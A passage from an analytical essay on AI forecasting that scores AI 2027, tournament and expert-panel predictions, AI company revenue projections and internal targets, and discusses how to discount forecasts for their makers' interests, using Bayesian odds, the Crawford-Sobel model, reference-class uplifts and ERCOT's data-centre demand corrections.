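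The same post calls for the industry to pause or slow down. Its forecast rests on a published estimate from another organisation, METR, which gives readers less reason to suspect that the request shaped the forecast. Critics have disputed the inference rather than the motive. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR measured only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take decades mostly think the obstacles are outside AI research, such as in collecting data on other kinds of work, so METR's estimate gives them no reason to change their minds.

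Even so, optimists and sceptics disagree less about speed than they used to. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo gives more than a 50 percent chance to AI surpassing every human expert before 2029, while Ege Erdil gives it about 20 percent. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. In 2023 he thought automating remote work was 40 years away.

### How the predictions have scored

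In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario and estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The scenario's year of runaway progress begins 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, it would begin after 32 months, at the end of 2027, and finish in mid-2029.

| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
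|---|---|
| 85 percent on a standard coding test by mid-2025, up from 72 | 74.5 percent |
| Leading company's annualised revenue of $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion in June | Reached by October |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of rivals | 0 to 2 months |

They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on track, but some of these were easy to make. For instance, they admit that the passage on how companies train models to follow written rules was already true at publication.

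The 65 percent figure depends on how they averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so they averaged by category to keep computing power from dominating the result. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75 percent, and their median was 84 percent. They chose the less flattering method, which is reassuring in a self-assessment. In July, after more data came in, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note raising the figure to about 75 percent.

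In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. The section for early 2026, about the automation of coding, had held up well, but the section for mid-2026 had not. China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and American companies' security was worse than in the scenario. The largest error was in predicting how much the public would worry about AI, at least on the survey the team had picked.

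These scores support the scenario's prediction of steady technical progress better than its political predictions. They can't yet support either ending, because the events that distinguish the two haven't happened.

### Futures for governments and for investors

Government planners usually publish several scenarios instead of choosing one. For the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the UK's Government Office for Science described five versions of 2030. In one, powerful open models behave unpredictably. In another, many people lose their jobs to automation, and in a third, criminals exploit a "Wild West" of AI tools. In the fourth, a highly capable system seems safe, but no one is sure. In the last, AI falls short of expectations. The office presented these as aids to planning, not predictions. An official can use them to check whether a policy would hold up in all five, much as RAND's researchers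 recommend.

The International AI Safety Report of 2026, written by experts for a large group of governments, treats a slowdown or plateau, continued progress at the current rate, and a dramatic acceleration as plausible before 2030. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, also recommended *AI 2027* as a way to notice important questions, so someone can value both formats.

If a report presents five scenarios without probabilities, readers may treat them as equally likely, though hardly anyone believes they are. A ministry that would rather do nothing can also point to the mild scenario.

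Investors typically see a base case, an upside case and perhaps a downside case, and the forecaster chooses where that range sits. In June 2024 ARK Invest, a fund manager that held Tesla shares, projected a price of $2,600 in 2029, mostly from self-driving taxis. Its pessimistic case was $2,000 and its optimistic case was $3,100. The shares then traded at about $180, so even the pessimistic case was an elevenfold gain. ARK had taken the pessimistic and optimistic cases from the 25th and 75th percentiles of its simulations, so a quarter of the simulated outcomes were worse than the pessimistic case. None of the three cases described self-driving taxis failing.

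### An argued alternative

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* appeared in the same month as *AI 2027*, and people often read the two as rivals. *AI as Normal Technology* presents an argument rather than a story. It distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building useful products and getting people to adopt them, and argues that each stage has its own limit on how fast it can go. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly compare AI to electricity. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around the motors.

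"AI as Normal Technology" states that its title phrase is a description of current AI, a prediction and a recommendation about how to treat it. This is more candid about mixed purposes than claiming only to predict. But the essay gives few dated milestones, so nobody can calculate that the world is moving at, for example, 65 percent of the pace it predicts. The essay may be both less gripping than a scenario written as a thriller and harder to prove wrong.

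Later in 2025 the two groups wrote a joint article about where they agreed. They agreed that AGI in the strong sense, if it came soon, would not be a normal technology. Their disagreement is therefore mainly about whether and when such AI will arrive, which neither a vivid story nor an analogy with factories can settle.

### Does the use predict the choice?

| Scenario or set | Main use | Futures shown | Which one leads |
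|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Research and advocacy | Two endings, one timetable | Superintelligence in 2027, then extinction |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Research and advocacy | One | Gradual change over decades |
| UK 2030 scenarios | Government planning | Five | None |
| International AI Safety Report | Advice to governments | Three | None |
| ARK's Tesla forecast | Investment | Three | A fourteenfold gain |

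In these examples, a forecast's intended use predicts fairly well how many futures it presents. Authors with an argument to make present one or two, while planners present more and decline to rank them. Intended use predicts much less well how extreme the lead future is. Of the two works that mix research with advocacy, one leads with a very fast future and the other with a very slow one, and each choice suits the policies its authors prefer. These five well-known cases were chosen for their differences, so it is only a guess that the pattern holds for scenarios in general.

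A scenario's use can also change after publication. Around 2010, climate researchers developed four pathways for greenhouse gases. The highest, RCP8.5, gave modellers a warming signal strong enough to separate easily from natural variation. Many later studies and news stories called it "business as usual". In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* that RCP8.5 required about a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that its cumulative emissions had so far tracked the real ones closely and that it remained useful for planning to mid-century. A briefing paper that presents a single future may also have taken it from a larger set, which readers can look up.

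## Which forecasts came closest to what happened

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but some narrower AI forecasts have reached their target dates. Research panels predicted AI test scores, Anthropic and OpenAI told investors how much they expected to earn, and OpenAI set a research goal for September 2026. Anthropic's policy forecast of powerful AI is close enough to its date for a first check. In these cases, forecasters who stood to gain from fast progress were often more accurate than those who didn't.

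### What readers can score

Readers can score a forecast once its date has passed if people who disagree about AI would still agree on whether the event happened. They would agree on whether AI had scored 85 percent on a named test by June, but not on whether it had transformed science by 2026.

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25. If a forecaster gives an event a 10 percent chance and it happens, she gets 0.81, which looks terrible. But even if she is perfectly calibrated, one in ten of the events she gives a 10 percent chance will happen, so one early event can't prove that a low probability was wrong.

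Telling a good forecaster from a slightly worse one takes many questions. Suppose that when one forecaster says 70 percent, the event happens 70 percent of the time, and when another says 70 percent, it happens 60 percent of the time. By the usual statistical standards, an observer needs about 140 settled questions to tell them apart. AI questions may require more, because a single advance in AI can settle several of them the same way.

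### How the research panels did

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had little to gain from giving early dates. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known. On four measures of AI progress, AI did better than most participants expected.

| What happened | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance experts gave it |
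|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results favour the experts over the superforecasters, but they are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be, because the same surprise raised all four. Participants made their last changes on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and language models then improved faster than either group expected. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 based on the experts'.

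The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not cautious about new technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. Across all the settled questions, individual forecasters did no better than an algorithm that extended current trends.

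Forecasts over a shorter period did better. In a 2025 survey with 413 participants, AI Futures Project found that the median forecasts for that year were about right on AI test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, finished 16th and 41st, both in the top tenth. Their weakest results relative to other participants were on a set of AI research tasks, where both had predicted faster progress than occurred. The project named only staff who agreed to be named, so any who did badly may be missing.

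### A prize problem solved early

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. That August and September, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how likely AI was to solve another or substantially help solve it. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median answers as 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. The answers for 2040 varied widely, with a quarter of the experts giving 81 percent or more and another quarter giving 30 percent or less.

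AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems within a year. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used the company's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

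The first solution favors the experts who gave higher probabilities over those who gave 30 percent, but it doesn't refute the latter, since events with a 30 percent chance happen often. A reader who began with equal trust in a forecaster at 81 percent and one at 30 percent should now think there is a 73 percent chance that the first had the better model, because 81/(81 + 30) is 0.73. The solution's speed is stronger evidence against the median expert, whose 10 percent by 2027, if spread evenly, implied only a 4 or 5 percent chance in the first year. The median expert could still have been unlucky, but a second solution within three months makes that less plausible, even though the same improvement in AI led to both.

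Under the question's rules, however, AI hasn't solved anything yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that the Clay Institute must first accept the solution, which requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The answer for 2027 will therefore be "no". The process took seven years for the one problem solved earlier, and a similar delay would make the answer for 2030 "no" as well. Many experts who gave low probabilities cited the two-year rule, so their answers for 2027 and 2030 may reflect the rule more than their view of AI. Their answers for 2040 are a better guide to that view, because the delay matters much less over fifteen years.

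The experts disagreed partly over how far to trust an interested party. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Experts with high forecasts often treated this as strong evidence, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. One of the latter cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems. Hassabis was wrong about which company would solve one first, but his date was only about two months too early. The president's forecast was much less accurate, even though the president had no commercial interest in AI.

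Dan Mayland, the superforecaster interviewed by the institute, gave 2 percent for 2027 because of the two-year rule. For 2030 he gave 40 percent, about twice the median of either experts or superforecasters, mainly because he decided Hassabis was serious. He called this part of forecasting "a bullshit filter, essentially". Discounting Hassabis's statement because of his job would have made Mayland's forecast worse. Hassabis had an interest in being believed, but he also knew how DeepMind's work was going.

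Forecasters on the website Metaculus were also fairly cautious. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) stood at 38 percent in November 2025, with 230 forecasters. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (Metaculus, 2024), a stricter question because the AI must work alone, had a median answer of December 2035, though only 17 people had answered.

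Panels with little to gain from their forecasts have so far underestimated how fast AI would improve over several years. Their lack of a stake probably isn't the main cause, because forecasts for 2040 ranged from 10 to 95 percent among people in LEAP with equally little to gain. The experts who were furthest off tended to reason from how rarely anyone solves such problems, which is normally good practice but works poorly when the method of solving them changes.

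The 2022 panel's forecasts could miss by much more. Hadshar reports that superforecasters put 90 percent of their probability for "advanced AI" between 2035 and 2120, while the experts' range began in 2029. If a system passes the two-hour Turing test and meets the other three criteria before 2035, the date will fall outside the superforecasters' range.

### Revenue projections for investors

Revenue forecasts are easy to check if the forecast and the reported figure use the same measure. A company's *run rate* is usually its latest month of sales multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, this is far more than its revenue for that year. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of about $9 billion, but its revenue for the year was $4.585 billion. In *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, Forlini (2026) warns that leaked figures often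 rely on non-standard measures and reports that OpenAI declined to comment on how it calculates its run rate.

Anthropic's revenue projections were much too low. In early 2025, it projected about $2 billion for that year in its base case, which Osawa, Mascarenhas and Palazzolo describe as the most likely outcome, and $4 billion in its optimistic case. Its revenue exceeded both. Reuters' *Anthropic sees revenue potentially soaring to $34.5 billion in 2027* (2025) gives a base case of $12 billion for 2027 and an upper limit of $34.5 billion. According to Sacra, which quotes the prospectus, Anthropic earned $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 and $33.242 billion in the first nine months, nearly matching its best case for 2027 fifteen months early.

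Later projections, made with more data, were also too low. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* reported that Anthropic's optimistic case for 2026, as of 2025, was $15.2 billion. In October 2025, Reuters reported targets for the 2026 run rate of $20 billion in the base case and $26 billion in the best case. A year later, the run rate had reached $80 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was at least 14 times that of a year earlier, a rate of growth that few sensible base cases allow for.

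OpenAI's projections for investors were also too low, but by less. In 2024 it projected revenue of $11.6 billion for 2025 and $25.6 billion for 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly sets ambitious revenue target of $25 billion in two years*. Quartz reported that OpenAI later raised the 2025 figure to $12.7 billion, and actual revenue was about $13 billion. In 2026, revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second, according to Wheatley (2026), *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*, and $10 billion in the third, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. If the last quarter matches November's annual run rate of about $50 billion, the total for 2026 will be roughly $35 billion, more than a third above the projection.

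| Projection | Figure | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 revenue, projected in early 2025 | $2.2 billion (base) | $4.585 billion |
| Anthropic's 2026 revenue, projected in 2025 | $15.2 billion (optimistic) | $33.242 billion in nine months |
| Anthropic's 2026 run rate, projected in October 2025 | $20 billion (base), $26 billion (best) | $80 billion in October |
| OpenAI's 2025 revenue, projected in 2024 | $11.6 billion | About $13 billion |
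| OpenAI's 2026 revenue, projected in 2024 | $25.6 billion | $22.4 billion in nine months |

These results are the opposite of those for SPACs, where most of the projections that researchers could check were too high. Selection explains part of the contrast. Anthropic and OpenAI are the best-known AI start-ups because they grew so fast, and start-ups that promised billions and then closed don't appear in the table. The two companies may also have kept their projections low on purpose, since a company that will soon ask for more money benefits from having beaten its last forecast. But the forecasters in the AI Futures Project survey, who had no company to finance, also underestimated AI revenue. Demand seems to have surprised the companies and outside forecasters alike, so the low projections need not have been deliberate.

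OpenAI's forecasts of its costs were too low, as railway budgets tend to be. Quartz reported that OpenAI had expected to lose roughly $5 billion in 2024. RTTNews gives an operating loss of $8.78 billion for that year, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. In 2026 OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion in cash, which Forlini reports was more than planned. OpenAI's revenue forecasts were also too low, so an investor who checked only those would have thought the company too cautious.

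Investors have been paying for longer-range projections that nobody can check yet. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* concerns revenue two years away, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI expects more than $280 billion in 2030. A company that sets next year's figure too high has to explain the miss the next time it raises money, but it can raise money several times before anyone learns whether it was right about 2030. A good record on short forecasts therefore doesn't show that its long ones are reliable.

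Dario Amodei made one correct forecast that clearly served his company. In a December 2025 interview quoted by Fortune (2026), he said that perhaps the likeliest outcome was Anthropic's revenue passing OpenAI's within a year. It did so in the second quarter of 2026, with $11.6 billion to OpenAI's $6.7 billion.

### Internal targets

OpenAI's goal of an automated research intern by September 2026 is the clearest public test of a planning date. The company judged that it had met the goal, and the evidence in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is reasonable but incomplete. OpenAI's definition sets no minimum success rate, so nobody can say how close the result was. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and excluded cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates rose between January and July, but over half of the successful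 tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. These interventions don't mean that OpenAI missed the goal, because an intern also needs help and the definition includes human direction. A company that wanted an assistant to work unsupervised all day would judge the same results a failure.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and its revenue target for the first quarter of 2026. Its run rate in late November was about 20 percent below its internal target, which implies a target of roughly $62 billion. So in 2026 OpenAI was on course to beat the forecast it had given investors two years earlier but miss its internal targets. The older forecast was easier to beat because OpenAI made it before demand took off. The internal targets may also have been deliberately ambitious.

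Anthropic met an internal target of a $9 billion run rate by the end of 2025, whereas OpenAI seems to meet the goals it grades itself and miss those with an outside measure. The public record leaves out many ordinary successes and undisclosed failures, because outsiders mostly learn of internal targets when a company announces them or someone leaks a miss.

### Checking "powerful AI" item by item

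Anthropic's March 2025 submission to the White House defined powerful AI by four abilities. At its firmest, the submission forecast that such AI would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. That period has begun and will end around March 2027.

The first ability is intellect that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In mathematics, the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results meet this standard, since either would make a human mathematician famous for life. Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis, however, so that proof is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone. "Most disciplines" also includes biology and engineering, where AI has no comparable series of discoveries.

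AI comes closest to the second ability, using every interface available to a person doing digital work, including text, audio, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet. Forlini quotes an early tester who disliked much of OpenAI's latest model but praised its ability to operate a computer as "nuts".

The third is to work through complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when needed. OpenAI's agents spent 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, so AI can work for days on a problem with a clear answer. In everyday research, OpenAI reported frequent human interventions, which suggests that even a day's work often needs steering. Some of those interventions may have been feedback the definition allows.

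The last ability is to control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through a digital connection. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis had general-purpose models operate a simulated humanoid, and the best succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Models built for robots do better on narrow jobs. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a robot picked and packed car parts with 96 percent success. The definition sets no minimum success rate, so AI arguably has this ability already, though not reliably.

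Powerful AI had not arrived by early December 2026. If it hasn't arrived by the end of March 2027, the forecast on Anthropic's website will have been wrong, but the one in the submission will not, because it used the more cautious wording "as soon as".

Anthropic's forecast missed, but it still looks likely to prove closer than the one from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, given how far AI had come on the four abilities by the end of 2026. The experts gave 2050 as their median for a roughly similar event, AI that outperforms top professionals in non-physical work. If we treat both dates as forecasts of the experts' event, Anthropic's will be closer as long as the event happens before about 2038.

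### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can become true because people act on it. Suppose a laboratory has a 30 percent chance of reaching a goal by 2028 on its present budget and a 60 percent chance if investors double the budget. The investors will do so only if they think the chance is at least 50 percent. If the laboratory announces 30 percent, it gets no extra money and the chance stays at 30 percent, but if it announces 60 percent, it gets the money and the chance rises to 60 percent. Both forecasts are honest and accurate, and the laboratory has an obvious reason to prefer the second.

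Moore's Law worked in a similar way once the chip industry had adopted it as a schedule. Each supplier had to meet the schedule because its competitors believed in it and would take its orders if it fell behind. OpenAI's research targets could have the same effect, because money raised on the promise of an automated researcher pays for the chips that might produce one. OpenAI announced the targets on the day it completed a restructuring that, as Bellan noted, opened up new ways to raise capital.

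Missing a target can also make the next one harder to reach if it leaves the company with less money. Forlini suggests slowing revenue growth may be one reason OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. Wheatley adds that OpenAI's data-centre contracts depend on revenue growing to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so a shortfall could hurt its suppliers too.

A warning can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose an AI disaster has a 50 percent chance if nobody acts and a 10 percent chance if the government regulates, and the government will regulate only if forecasters put the danger at 30 percent or more. If they announce 50 percent, the government regulates, the danger falls to 10 percent, and the warning looks exaggerated. If they announce 10 percent, the government does nothing and the danger stays at 50 percent. No single number would be correct, so they can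 be accurate only by stating both probabilities and what each depends on.

Amodei warned the Senate about biological attacks in 2023, and the two to three years he gave ended in July 2026. His forecast is hard to score because AI companies had meanwhile trained their models to refuse to help with such attacks, partly in response to warnings like his. A lack of attacks therefore doesn't show that he was wrong. It doesn't show that the safeguards worked either, because the danger may have been smaller than he thought. Testing models without their safeguards would be more informative than counting attacks.

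### Bias and accuracy

Hassabis and Amodei had plain reasons to predict fast progress and came close, while the superforecasters of 2022 had no such reason and predicted far slower progress than occurred. Accuracy doesn't prove that a forecaster was unbiased. Suppose an analyst privately expects an AI milestone in 2034 but tells investors 2029 to please them, and it happens in 2028. Her exaggerated forecast was off by only one year, although the date she really expected was off by six.

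From 2022 to 2026, AI advanced faster than most people expected. In such a period, forecasters who predict early dates look accurate whether they are well informed or only promoting something. Cases where events moved more slowly than forecast are more useful for telling the two apart, and in several of them the errors matched the forecasters' interests or public positions. OpenAI overestimated its user numbers and underestimated its costs, and *AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred.

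Forecasters' responses to disappointing news can also reveal bias. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025, which somewhat weakened their public case. Anthropic has so far had reason only to raise its 2028 projection, from at most $70 billion to at least $190 billion. If its sales slow, investors will learn more about its bias from how quickly it lowers that figure than from the forecasts it has beaten.

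## How much to discount a forecast for its purpose

A forecaster who wants people to expect AGI soon may predict it whether or not it is coming. To work out how far to discount the prediction, a reader can apply Scott Alexander's test for evidence to it, which is based on Bayes' rule.

### Weighing an advocate's word

Suppose a reader gives an event a 30 percent chance of happening before 2030. An advocate of urgent regulation would say "before 2030" with probability 0.9 if that is true and 0.6 if it is false. A disinterested forecaster would say it with probability 0.7 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. When the advocate says it, the reader's belief should rise to

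$$\frac{0.3\times0.9}{0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.6}=\frac{0.27}{0.69}=0.39.$$

The same sum for the disinterested forecaster gives 0.21/0.35, or 60 percent. If either of them says "not before 2030" instead, the belief falls.

| Speaker | Belief after "before 2030" | Belief after "not before 2030" |
|---|---|---|
| Advocate | 39% | 10% |
| Disinterested forecaster | 60% | 14% |

The advocate's "not before 2030" changes the reader's belief more than the disinterested forecaster's does, because she rarely says it when the event will happen before then. But a statement against interest isn't always strong evidence. If the advocate said "before 2030" 90 percent of the time when it was true and 85 percent of the time when it was false, her rare denials would be close to random, and one of them should lower the reader's belief only to 22 percent.

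The arithmetic is quicker with odds, where a 30 percent belief is 3 to 7. The advocate's forecast of "before 2030" multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and the disinterested forecaster's multiplies them by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. Three advocates who reached their views independently multiply the odds by 1.5 three times, which raises the belief to 59 percent, about the same as one disinterested forecaster would. If all three advocates had read the same essay, their forecasts would count for little more than one.

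A forecaster's inside knowledge can make up for the bias that comes from having a stake. Suppose a laboratory's chief executive would say "before 2030" with probability 0.95 if that were true and 0.4 if it were false, while an academic with no stake and little information would say it with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. A reader who starts with a belief of 30 percent should raise it to about 50 percent after hearing the executive, but only to about 35 percent after hearing the academic.

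All these probabilities are invented. A reader can estimate real ones from a forecaster's past statements on questions that have since been settled, by counting how often the forecaster said "soon" about things that happened and about things that didn't. Most AI forecasters have made few such statements, so the estimate will be rough.

### When the adviser expects a discount

This method assumes that the advocate's habits stay the same. If she knows that readers will discount her forecast, she can inflate it by the same amount beforehand. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, works out how much information still reaches readers in such cases.

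In the standard example from their model, the right level of spending is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. An adviser knows the right level, but the minister who sets the spending doesn't. He wants to spend exactly the right amount, and he knows that she wants him to spend 0.1 more than that. For each of them, the loss is proportional to the square of the gap between actual spending and the level they want. The adviser can tell the minister anything without penalty, but she can't prove any of it.

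No exact figure from her is credible. If the minister believed her, she would report 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. If he subtracted 0.1 from whatever she reported, she would report 0.7. But a vaguer statement can survive. Let her say only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at $x$. After "low" the minister's best choice is the middle of the lower range, $x/2$, and after "high" it is the middle of the upper range, $(1+x)/2$. She will keep to the dividing line only if, at that point, the level she wants is midway between his two choices. With a bias of $b$, this requires

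$$x+b=\frac12\left(\frac{x}{2}+\frac{1+x}{2}\right),\quad\text{so}\quad x=\frac12-2b.$$

With a bias of 0.1, the line between "low" and "high" falls at 0.3. The minister spends 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". If the right level is 0.25, the adviser wants 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she has no reason to lie. A third message would be credible only if her bias were below about 0.083. With a bias of 0.25, the line falls at 0, so she would say "high" whatever the right level was, and the minister should ignore her and spend 0.5.

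With a bias of 0.1, an adviser who says only "low" or "high" still cuts the minister's average squared error by 63 percent compared with having no adviser. In this model too, the statement against the adviser's interest is more informative, because "low" narrows the answer to a range of 0.3, compared with 0.7 for "high".

For AI forecasts, the model suggests reading a committed advocate's "2028" as "soon". Adjusting the date by a fixed number of years gives a precise answer, but the advocate may already have allowed for that adjustment. She can convey more than the model implies if readers can check her reasons or if she loses something by being wrong, because she can then no longer make claims without consequence.

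### Corrections from past projects

A sincere optimist has no reason to exaggerate more when others correct for the optimism, so a fixed correction works better on optimism bias than on strategic misrepresentation. The best-developed correction is *reference-class forecasting*, which replaces a planner's reasoning about one project with the record of similar ones. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, sets out the procedure:

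1. Choose a class of finished projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to resemble the new one.
2. Find the distribution of their outcomes.
3. Use that distribution to correct the estimate for the new project.

In 2004 the UK Department for Transport began requiring such corrections from local authorities that applied for its funding. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi had derived them from cost overruns on completed projects. Four-fifths of the road projects, for example, had overrun by 32 percent or less, so a planner who wants an 80 percent chance of staying within budget adds 32 percent to the estimate.

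| Project type | Completed projects in the class | Uplift for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Uplift for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% |

The two columns separate a correction for bias from a justified adjustment for the user's losses. On a rail project, 40 percent corrects the typical error. The other 17 points are a safety margin for a funder who can't easily find more money. A funder with many projects doesn't need the margin, because savings on some will offset overruns on others.

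The first recorded use was on a proposed Edinburgh tram line. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Consultants from Arup, who reviewed the plan for the Scottish Parliament, applied the rail uplifts to the base cost and got £357 million for even odds of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80 percent chance. The guidance allowed a smaller uplift if the promoter had strong evidence of better risk control, but Arup found little such evidence.

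For other kinds of project, HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* gives ranges from the engineering firm Mott MacDonald's 2002 study of past projects. Appraisers add 2 to 24 percent to the estimated cost of a standard building and 6 to 66 percent to that of non-standard civil engineering. They also add 3 to 25 percent to the estimated duration of non-standard civil engineering works. HM Treasury recommends these generic figures only for appraisers who lack more robust data. For IT systems, probably the closest category to an AI project, Flyvbjerg quotes a range of 10 to 200 percent from the same study. The corrected estimate for a £100 million system could therefore be anywhere from £110 million to £300 million, depending on the appraiser's judgement.

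An average correction also doesn't help planners distinguish good projects from bad ones. Flyvbjerg argues that overruns vary widely enough to change how projects rank. He is answering a claim planners sometimes make, that biased estimates do no harm if every project is wrong by the same margin. For example, if two rail lines are each estimated at £100 million but will cost £105 million and £185 million, adding 40 percent puts both estimates at £140 million.

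Deliberate misstatement is harder to correct. A promoter who knows that the ministry will add 57 percent can submit a lower figure, just as the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model raises hers. Flyvbjerg concedes that people who gain from a biased forecast have little interest in a method that removes the bias, and he recommends independent review and penalties alongside the uplifts.

### Data-centre demand in Texas

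The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's power grid, has used a formula to correct one kind of AI-related forecast. It collects utilities' forecasts of demand from data centres and other large users. Developers ask utilities for power partly to hold a place in the queue. A developer who wants one 500-megawatt (MW) site may apply in three places, which adds 1,500 MW to the forecasts without anyone lying.

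ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025) made three reductions, one after another.

| What ERCOT changed | Correction | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Start dates of large projects | 180 days later | Average delay of projects due to start in 2022–24 |
| Power requested by data centres, except cryptocurrency mines | Cut to 49.8% | Peak use at data centres that were due to start in 2022–24 |
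| Projects with a utility executive's letter but no signed contract | Cut to 55.4% | Share of such projects due in 2024 that had been connected |

A 1,000 MW data centre with a signed contract therefore counted as 498 MW. One with only a letter counted as 276 MW, because both cuts applied. Multiplying the cuts is reasonable because one allows for data centres using less power than requested and the other for projects that never connect. Ascend Analytics' *Texas Hits New Peak Demand Record, but Supply Constraints will Limit Growth* reports that the cuts lowered the forecast for 2030 from 208 gigawatts (GW) to 138 GW. The total fell by only a third because it includes homes and ordinary businesses, whose forecast demand ERCOT didn't cut.

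The data-centre figure probably comes from a small sample. Butler (2025), in *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations*, reported that data centres approved for 2,805 MW had used at most 1,397 MW, which is also 49.8 percent. ERCOT applied the ratio to requests many times that size. In June 2026, ERCOT (2026) observed peak use of 3,966 MW, or 44 percent, at large sites approved for 8,926 MW. This roughly agrees with the earlier ratio, but it covers other large users as well as data centres. Both ratios may be too low for the long run, because a new site can take years to reach full size.

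In April 2026, a preliminary forecast based on the utilities' figures put demand in 2032 at 367,790 MW, more than four times the highest the grid had ever served. One utility, Oncor, reported 109,554 MW of large projects by that year, according to Texas Scorecard. ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, called the forecast "higher than expected future load growth" in a statement quoted by Utility Dive. The forecast was already too high for its first summer. It implied about 112,000 MW, but the new record set in July was 91,308 MW, according to *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years* (Cobler, 2026).

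ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) gave the state's utility regulator two ways to adjust the forecast. One was to apply another percentage cut, based on how many of the computing projects due by March 2026 had connected. The other was to count only the most mature projects in Batch Zero, a new joint study of large connection requests. In June the regulator chose Batch Zero, as ERCOT had recommended. The 49.8 and 55.4 percent cuts are therefore the latest published percentages, but the 2026 forecast doesn't use them.

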